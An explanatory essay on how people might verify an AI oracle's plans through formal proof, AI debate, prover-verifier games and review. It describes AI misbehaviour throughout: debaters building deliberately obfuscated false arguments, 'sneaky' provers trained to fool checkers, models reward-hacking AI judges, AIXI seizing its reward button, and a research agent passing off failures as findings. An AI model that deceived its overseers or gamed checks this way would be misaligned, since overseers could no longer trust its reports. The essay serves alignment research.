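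Machine-checking a proof is much stronger than asking one protein predictor to check another, because an AI would have to exploit a bug in the checker to get a false theorem accepted. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, warned in The Indian Express that a bug in Lean's kernel could let invalid reasoning through. The verifiers of the Riemann proof made such an attack difficult by running several checkers on an inert export of the proof, which kept the checkers away from any malicious code in the original files. Mint reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

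Karnofsky's rule that users should act only on plans they understand would be too strict here, as it was for medicines that people have tested. Many theorems in number theory are conditional on the Riemann Hypothesis. If Claude's proof of the hypothesis is correct, mathematicians can drop that condition from all of them without understanding any of the proof.

Mathematicians do lose something when they accept a machine-checked proof that nobody can follow. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that they wanted to understand the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, not only to get it. Knowing that a proof passed the check also doesn't help someone who wants to change the theorem slightly, because only a person who knows why the proof works can guess which changes it would survive. This is a practical problem for an oracle's user, since people rarely carry out a plan exactly as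 written.

### Why a plan has no such checker

A theorem about a plan has to take roughly this form:

if M and P, then G.

M is a model of how the world works, P is the plan, and G is the goal. The kernel can check that G follows from M and P, but no kernel can check that M matches the world or that G is what the user wants.

Suppose someone corrects the fuel theorem, and Lean confirms that a flight needing 400 litres can be completed with 500. The 400-litre figure came from a wind forecast. If a headwind raises the real figure to 520, the plane runs out of fuel even though the theorem is still true.

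The Navier–Stokes result is a real example. OpenAI explains in its announcement that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the singularity would mark a point where the equations stop describing the fluid. The proof is about the equations, so checking it can't show what the fluid does. By contrast, most physicists are confident in Yang–Mills theory without needing a proof that it exists, because its predictions already match their measurements.

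A bad model can make a plan easier to prove safe. Suppose one line in a long model of an aircraft puts the tank's capacity at 500 litres or more, and another line puts it at 400 or less. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every claim about that aircraft's safety has a valid proof. Lean's list of axioms wouldn't reveal the contradiction, because the two lines are assumptions in the theorem, not axioms. An oracle that searched for provably safe plans might well find such a contradiction before its designers did.

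Formal proof works better for plans that consist mostly of software, where the model is a description of a programming language or a chip. CompCert, for instance, is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and Xavier Leroy and colleagues formally proved much of it correct. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had tested compilers with randomly generated code and found errors in every one. In CompCert, the errors that produced wrong instructions were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The proof was still worth having, but for a plan to cure a disease or run an economy, nearly everything that could go wrong is outside what a proof would cover.

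Specifying the goal, G, is even harder. An oracle could prove everything it claims about its storage plan, and the plan could still overwrite everyone's music. To prevent that, someone has to think of adding a rule against it to G, just as users had to think of asking about it in a follow-up question.

Yudkowsky remarked in 2012 that the difficulty lies in proving the right thing. Mathematicians have had more than a century and a half to agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis means, but an oracle's user would need a new formal goal for almost every plan. The obvious way to get one is to have an AI translate the user's request. Meta's textbooks show how badly that can go even when the original text is precise, and everyday requests are vaguer. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. A program could still conceivably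 handle ordinary cases and decline the rest, but they consider even that an open problem.

An advantage of writing a goal down exactly is that people can see what is wrong with it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky complains that when would-be designers hear how their AI would go wrong, they usually answer that they didn't mean that. He credits Marcus Hutter as a rare exception. Hutter had defined his ideal agent, AIXI, so precisely that after some discussion he could see that it would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button. But AIXI's goal is only to collect as much reward as possible, which fits in one equation. A goal that covered everything people would object to losing would be far longer, and the user would again have something too large to check.

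## Having a second AI dispute the answer

A proof checker needs an exact model of the world and an exact goal, and few plans have either. Debate uses a human judge instead, so the claims can stay in ordinary language. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue over an answer in a zero-sum game, in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Both systems see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information.

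The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates does best by telling the truth, because a lie gives its opponent a way to win.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, and the judge likes the idea of somewhere warm. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind, without either side listing everything relevant about both places. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to her first proposal.

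### One line instead of the whole tree

In the nine-leaf chess tree from earlier, White can guarantee +1 by playing move A. Suppose Alice claims that White can get at least +1. She plays A, and Bob chooses Black's reply. His best reply scores +1, so the judge sees that Alice was right. If she had claimed +3, Bob could have refuted her whatever she played. Against move C, for example, he would choose the reply that scores 0, not the one that scores +9. The judge looks at only one final position, although the complete reason for the answer contains five.

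Debate saves the judge much more work when the tree is deeper. If Alice claims that White can force checkmate within 12 half-moves, she picks White's moves and Bob picks Black's. The judge reads about 12 moves instead of billions of positions, and only has to confirm that the moves are legal and the game ends in checkmate.

A chess engine's main line is as short as the line played in a debate, but the engine chooses the moves for both sides. In a debate, Bob chooses half the moves and wants Alice's claim to fail, so the judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from a single line. That line still doesn't prove the claim, because Bob might overlook Black's only defence. Alice would then win with a false claim, and the judge would have no way to tell.

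### How far a limited judge can get

Irving and colleagues compare debates of different lengths by the questions they let a judge answer.

| Statements the judge hears | Questions the judge can get right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can work out alone | Adding up a bill |
| One | Those with a short certificate | Whether 8,051 has factors |
| Two | Those where a proposal must survive any single objection | The best holiday, if the judge can compare any two places |
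| Many | Those where every objection may need its own answer | Who wins a game with a limit on its length |

If H is the judge's verdict on a question q after hearing statements x₁, x₂ and so on, Alice can win when

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

Irving and colleagues use a standard theorem about formulas of this kind to show that debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. The judge needs only polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve when its memory use is limited in the same way, however long it takes. A program can search an enormous game tree in little memory by following one line of play at a time and erasing it before starting the next. A debate about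 the result can be short even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 primes up to 1,048,576, when there are 82,025. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to check 20 additions and test that number.

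Computer scientists had already shown that a judge could settle PSPACE problems with the help of only one untrusted system. In an interactive proof, the judge can toss coins and puts questions to a single prover with unlimited computing power. In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan to prove that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE.

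The method turns the question into claims about polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ − 2x + 5. Two different polynomials of degree 20 agree at no more than 20 points. So if the prover gives a false polynomial and the judge picks one of a million points at random, the chance that the false polynomial matches the true one there is at most 1 in 50,000. The judge then asks the prover to justify the value at that point with another polynomial, and repeats this until the claim is simple enough for the judge to calculate. If the prover's first claim was false, its final number will almost certainly differ from the one the judge calculates.

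An interactive proof works even when no honest system is available, because the judge's random choices do the job that Bob does in a debate. But the question has to be stated in exact algebra. For checking a plan to cure a disease, an interactive proof has the same limits as a formal proof.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The PSPACE result describes perfect players and an idealised judge. For real AI systems to behave similarly, several other things have to be true:

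1. The honest side can find the flaw in a false argument.
2. The judge rules correctly on the last small claim, even if it conflicts with what the judge already believed.
3. The two systems are about equally capable and don't cooperate to fool the judge.
4. Training gets the systems close enough to perfect play.
5. Any evidence that the debaters show the judge is genuine.

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, the competing programs could not fake evidence. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, didn't. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels from the image to show the judge. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent with six pixels from a debate in which the lying program had to name its digit at the start. If any wrong answer counted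 as a win for the lying program, accuracy was only 74.4 per cent.

The most demanding assumption is that the honest side can find the flaw. Bob can point to the wrong half of Alice's range only if he knows how many primes each half contains. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side in the original design may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They describe debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps.

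A drawback of this approach, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. A system that wrote a large program would have to document how and why every piece of it works and answer every plausible criticism.

### An error that neither side can find

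*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems, and on remedies found for several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to make a vague statement and later claim that it meant whatever was convenient. The remedy was to save a copy of the AI debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy. Because the copy dates from before the debate turned to a particular part of the argument, it can't adjust its answers to fit that part.

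Some researchers studying debate between AIs had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments whose conclusion both debaters know is wrong, though neither can tell which step contains the error.

Suppose an oracle defends a harmful plan with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. In each round of the debate, the remaining steps are divided into ten equal parts and the critic chooses one to examine, so a single step remains after three rounds. A critic that can identify the false step can lead the judge to it every time. A critic that can't has to guess, with a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the right part in each round and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false step. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and accepts the harmful plan.

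A judge who checked 100 of the 1,000 steps at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding the error, and would need to check 950 for a 95 per cent chance. An argument that can survive some false steps is easier to test. If the conclusion could fail only when at least 100 steps were false, checking 30 at random would expose a false conclusion about 96 per cent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater says that the number has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could say which would have made progress towards factorising the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form.

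The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The dishonest debater makes many claims, each of which would certainly help the false answer and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true. Of 20 such claims, about ten are false, and together they can support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an argument like this for every physics question they had studied.

Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and a mistake in any of many places could have ruined it. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

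An AI could know a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Experts often recognise a bad answer from long experience, without an argument that a layperson could follow. AI systems also learn by generalising from data, so their knowledge may be similarly hard to explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version people could check is too long for the AI to write out. The critic's knowledge may then not help it find the mistake in the long version.

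Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with that power, which is far less than PSPACE. They also thought many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check this way.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to deal with this. The critic no longer has to find the error. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it the estimator and its opponent the prover. The debate works like this:

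1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the original question. If they imply a change in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If they imply the opposite, it loses the difference.
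5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two systems repeat the process on it.
6. The last claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can say that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and that one of them is false, so the argument fails. The prover now has to find a mistake in these figures. If it picks a claim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases where the claim is true and loses 0.9 in the case where it is false. On average it gains

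0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

In this design, the dishonest prover would have to find the error to benefit from it, and it can't. The older design required the honest side to find the error.

A dishonest estimator could give the same figures when all ten claims are true. The honest prover would then say "too low" and gain 0.1 each time. But the estimator would have replaced a true conclusion with a false one by lowering each figure only 10 points, so its penalty at this step would be small compared with the damage.

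Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answers to its claims with a probability of at most ε each can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. When a conclusion needs all ten claims, ρ is 10. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most of them do, the estimator has to remove two of the eight to overturn the conclusion. If it spreads the doubt evenly, it must lower the probability of each of the eight by 25 points, so ρ is 4. The penalty for lying is therefore larger, and it comes in every debate rather than occasionally. The payoffs also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching a lie late outweighs earlier losses.

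Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every claim in it wins against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that does well on average without using too much more computation than the prover. This second result doesn't require stability. The estimator can defeat any unstable argument, true or not, so a good plan that rests on one will lose. They suggest handling mathematical claims separately with the proof assistant Lean.

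The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find it. The procedure for constructing it needs the true answers at every step, which could take exponential time to get. The proven limit on the estimator's size also grows eightfold with each extra claim per round. With ten claims, this factor alone is about a billion, so the prover has to split its arguments into very few claims. The guarantees are averages over many questions, so they don't ensure a correct answer about any single plan. Nobody knows how many real plans have stable arguments.

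An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

In a comment under the announcement of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it had solved the problem she described in 2020. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated was always safe, but the difficulty was to stay safe without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She is right that the new design still rejects many honest arguments, though it defines more precisely which ones it can accept.

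### Debates with real judges

Most experiments have used the simpler kind of debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported encouraging results with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Human judges answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate between language models, compared with 60 per cent without one. When weaker language models were the judges, they answered 76 per cent correctly with a debate and 48 per cent without. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, which gave honest debaters evidence that dishonest ones couldn't fabricate.

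This advantage largely disappears when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which debate without such a text didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. An oracle's user is closer to this situation, because the oracle knows more by reasoning better, not because it has a hidden document that would settle the matter.

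Carro and colleagues tested this situation with 507 people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and the participant could question it.

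| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, after a debate on a related question | 51% | 58% |
| Groups of people with weighted voting | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Only the improvements for people after a debate, for groups and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Debate did better than a single persuasive adviser, which is what Karnofsky's user would have. But guessing would get half of these questions right, and with about 100 people in each experiment, 58 per cent isn't clearly better than that. The debates mostly raised people with mistaken beliefs to the accuracy of guessing or slightly above it. This is a real improvement, but it isn't enough to justify approving a dangerous plan.

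In panels of similar AI judges, judges in the minority who started with the right answer gave it up more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct judges were more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

The debaters in these experiments had no training in debate. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training a model to win debates against itself made judges more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Under ordinary training, the model learned to exploit the judge, and the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed. When an opponent pointed out faults, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there, though it remained below what training on known correct answers achieved.

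A second AI that disputes the answer can reduce the danger of training an oracle on approval, because it removes some of the reward for arguments that only sound right. The researchers could measure this benefit because the questions had known answers, but it is still unclear whether it carries over to questions without them. The gap in ability between the overseer and the AI also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap, but all four worked less well as the AI became stronger.

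### Solutions written for a checker

A prover-verifier game trains one system to write answers that another can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems in 2024. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict which were correct. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

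The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to write clear solutions, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. An oracle's designers would face the same choice between accuracy and clarity. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn from solutions already marked right or wrong.

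### Weak chess players with dishonest advisers

Chess players have tried a version of the oracle user's problem. The forum post *Deception Chess* describes a game in which a weak player, rated roughly 800 to 900, got advice from three players rated around 1500 to 1600. One adviser was honest and two wanted him to lose, and he didn't know which was which. His opponent was a chess program somewhat weaker than the advisers. The player and his advisers discussed the moves for about two and a half hours.

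He won, but afterwards he gave one of the deceivers a 70 per cent chance of being the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves and hadn't tried to work out whom to trust. He said that the advisers suggested moves he wouldn't have found but could recognise as good, and that judging a move was much easier than inventing one. Karnofsky's procedure needs users to be able to judge suggestions they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

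The deceivers also made mistakes. One spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust, but the opponent was losing badly before he could exploit it. He once made up a warning that White's queen would get trapped, to discourage the player from a move that all three advisers thought was best. A computer later showed that the queen really would have been trapped, so his lie may have saved the game for the player.

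The organiser ran only one more game. This time the player was a beginner and the advisers had ratings of about 1900. The beginner followed a deceiver's advice to take a rook, lost his queen and then the game. The honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder. But the beginner was short of time and couldn't follow lines more than a move or two long, so the advisers had mostly argued in general terms. Two games are too few to show how common either outcome is, but the second shows how a debate can fail even when the honest side knows the flaw and says so.

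### Which parts of a plan a debate could check

A debate is most useful when it narrows a dispute over a large claim to a small one that the judge can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a long piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to whether a library behaves as its documentation describes. The final question is which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses the same principle to rank models on problems too hard for the judges, who rule only on whether one specific, falsifiable claim is correct.

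The claims in an oracle's plan explanation differ in whether they lead to a question like this.

| Claim in the explanation | Where the dispute could end | Whether the judge can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan frees 200 gigabytes | The size of particular files | Yes, by looking |
| The plan destroys nothing of value | A recording that it would overwrite | Yes, once the critic names it |
| The protein doesn't attach to heart muscle | The result of a laboratory test | Only after someone runs the test |
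| The molecule looks harmless, judging from millions of others | Nothing smaller | No |
| The benefits are worth the risk | How much one group should risk for another | Only by the judge's own values |

Debate guards against omissions better than anything a user could do alone. The person who asked for a fusion generator never thought to ask about bombs. A second AI would have had a reason to mention them, because doing so would have won it the debate. But it has to know about the danger and expect the judge to care. It may also gain by raising dangers that aren't real. If neither side can settle the matter, as with the supposedly trapped queen, the judge has to guess.

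When two AIs debate a claim about the physical world, they can identify the measurement their dispute depends on. This could save a lot of laboratory work, but somebody still has to make the measurement. If an effect takes 20 years to appear, the judge would have to rule without that measurement.

Values pose a different problem, because the theory treats the judge's final verdict as correct. Irving and colleagues wondered whether people could be argued out of mistaken moral beliefs, and suggested using several judges or choosing less biased ones. Neither helps if nearly everyone shares the bias. Irving has since warned that systematic human error could make the result unsafe even if the debate works as designed. His example is AI safety research, where many organisations plan to rely on methods like debate. People would judge whether a new safety scheme works, and he notes that people love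 to be optimistic about such schemes.

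## Whether a plan can be both powerful and checkable

Formal proofs, trials and debates let people check some plans that they couldn't check by reading. In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that these methods wouldn't work for the plans that matter most. His essay *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from AI far more capable than people, and points 28 to 30 generalize his objection to Karnofsky.

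### Points 28 to 30

The three points run as follows:

- **Point 28.** A powerful AI examines options that people wouldn't think of. People can't check all of these in their heads or foresee everything that would follow from its output.
- **Point 29.** The output has its effects through the real world, which people only partly understand. They therefore can't tell from the output whether the effects will be good.
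- **Point 30.** If people couldn't have made the plan themselves, it relies on something they didn't know, at the very least that these actions lead to this result. They can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else the plan would do.

Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world. He means powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act, a task big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on, only to indicate the size of the task, and doesn't recommend it. He thinks people would find methods that work if they had a century and unlimited retries, so he isn't claiming that anything here is impossible in principle. But a fatal mistake allows no retry.

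Point 36 gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

This illustration also exposes a gap in point 30. People can confirm a fact they didn't know once somebody tells them. A teacher with a pump could show a thirteenth-century craftsman that air cools as it expands, and the craftsman could then build a small machine and feel the air cool.

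The craftsman still wouldn't know what else the machine does. In 1930, the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chemicals of this family destroy the ozone layer. Midgley's audience could check both claims, but nobody at the time knew enough about the upper atmosphere to ask about the effect on ozone. This supports point 29 and also shows that people already act on plans whose effects they can't fully trace. In this case they avoided the worst of the harm because the damage built up slowly and governments could phase the chemicals out.

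The three points contain a modest claim, that some powerful plans are uncheckable, and a strong one, that *every* plan powerful enough to avert catastrophe is uncheckable. The quiet pawn moves and the refrigerant make the modest claim hard to deny. A single exception would refute the strong claim, and Yudkowsky's main evidence for it is that nobody has managed to name one. Karnofsky's users would have to discard some good plans if only the modest claim is true, but every plan that could avert the catastrophe if the strong claim is true.

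### The case for checkable help

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI might permanently disempower humanity, and that people have to get its alignment right on the first critical try. But he called the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research and development.

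When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that physicists can confirm that general relativity fits the observations far more easily than they could have invented it. He added that testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one. He also included software, provided the reviewer can run the program, get clear explanations of it and ask for good tests.

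Christiano also rejected the idea that the AI has to help through one pivotal act. He thought AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. People would then mostly need to check research results, and oracles could still be useful even if the strong claim were true of pivotal acts. He said his hopes didn't rest mainly on checking being easy.

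In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded to Gwern Branwen's argument that people will build agents anyway because agents achieve more. Byrnes replied that people will have to agree at some point not to build the most dangerous systems, and that oracles are a good place to stop. A rule that advanced AI may only display pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors would have some chance of enforcing it. A rule about how much impact an agent may have would be much vaguer. If an oracle turned out to be too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one.

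Byrnes assumed that developers could build oracles that answer honestly and don't manipulate anyone, so his essay isn't evidence that people could check an oracle's plans. People would need to check those plans in the bootstrapping step, because they would be following an AI's advice on how to build a more powerful AI. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the essay has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

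### Whether checking is easier in general

Wentworth, who came up with the fusion generator scenario, argues that checking isn't generally easier than inventing. People think it is because they think of problems like equations and passwords, where a right answer is easy to recognise. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly, so saying that checking is easy for problems in NP is almost true by definition.

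His counterexample concerns whether a computer program eventually stops. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop.

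A customer who wants a program that stops can simply reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Engineers do something similar with safety margins. A town that needs a bridge to carry 10 tonnes can ask for one that clearly carries 20, so nobody has to judge a borderline design. Wentworth replies that this works less well against an adversary, who would look for something that seems obviously fine but isn't.

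In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth predicts that if he researched his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He expects people who hand safety research to AI to have the same problem. He still thinks handing over most of this research has a real chance of working, though he doesn't expect it to.

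One reader disagreed, saying that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed. Another common reply is that Christiano claimed only that checking is *easier* than building, not that it's easy. A refrigerator with hidden faults would count against his claim only if building a better one took less effort than finding the faults.

This reply saves Christiano's claim but makes it less useful for the dispute about oracles. Let g be the effort people would need to invent a plan, and v the effort they would need to check it. Christiano's claim is that v < g. An oracle's user needs v < b, where b is the most effort the user can put into checking. If people could never have invented the plan, g has no upper limit, so v can be smaller than g and still be far more effort than anyone could put in. The user also needs the check to catch harmful plans reliably,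 which neither inequality guarantees.

### A factorisation, a bridge and a hidden fault

Factorisation is the clearest support for Christiano's view. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes, which are practically impossible to recover from their product but take a split second to check by multiplying. An oracle that could factor such products would be powerful, because much of the internet's security depends on nobody being able to. An answer can therefore be important, beyond human ability to find, and completely checkable. But multiplying the factors confirms only that they are right, not whether somebody will use them to impersonate a bank.

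Even if a computer tried a million bridge designs before choosing one, an engineer can check in a minute whether a simple beam in it can take the bending. A beam of length L that rests on its ends and carries a load w on every metre bends most in the middle, where the bending moment is wL²/8. For 20 metres and 30 kilonewtons per metre, this is 1,500 kilonewton-metres, which the engineer can compare with the steel's limit.

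London's Millennium Bridge passed its checks and opened in June 2000. Within hours it was swaying from side to side, and it closed two days later. Standards at the time covered the downward force of footsteps but not the small sideways force. When the bridge moved a little, people adjusted their steps to it, which made it move more. Engineers fixed the problem with dampers, and nobody was badly hurt. The bridge's designers were human and had no wish to hide anything, yet competent checkers still missed an effect that nobody had thought to check for.

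Software is even harder to check, because someone may have hidden the fault on purpose. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a remote computer took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a widely used compression tool. One of its maintainers, known only as Jia Tan, had made useful contributions for more than two years and then added concealed code that could give an attacker control of other people's machines. By the time Freund found it, the code had reached test versions of several operating systems.

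Other engineers confirmed the fault soon after Freund described it. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that people are bad at finding every bug in a large program but can tell fairly easily whether a bug that someone points out is real. Debate relies on this difference, but somebody still has to find the fault, and in the xz case that happened only because Freund was curious about a half-second delay.

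### What happened to code review

Programmers now check AI work every day, usually in the form of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague reads before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

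Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in an equally long period at the end of the study. The number that got no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the extra work went into approving changes without comment.

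The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers weren't significantly more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss a carefully hidden fault like the one in xz Utils, because developers don't reverse a change until they know something is wrong with it.

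This is one company, which gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, but other reports are similar. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests got no review at all, and another, of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help them review didn't find it easier to keep up.

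### Experts judging research on their own questions

A research plan is harder to check than code because nobody can run it to see whether it works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts can judge the result. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's new data differ from its earlier data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question, without access to the original paper. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

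They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One author objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

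The AI reviewers the agents consulted made many of the same criticisms. One pointed out that six failed statistics don't establish that nothing works. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, yet the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI could recognise a bad paper but couldn't write a good one, which looks like good evidence for Christiano. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

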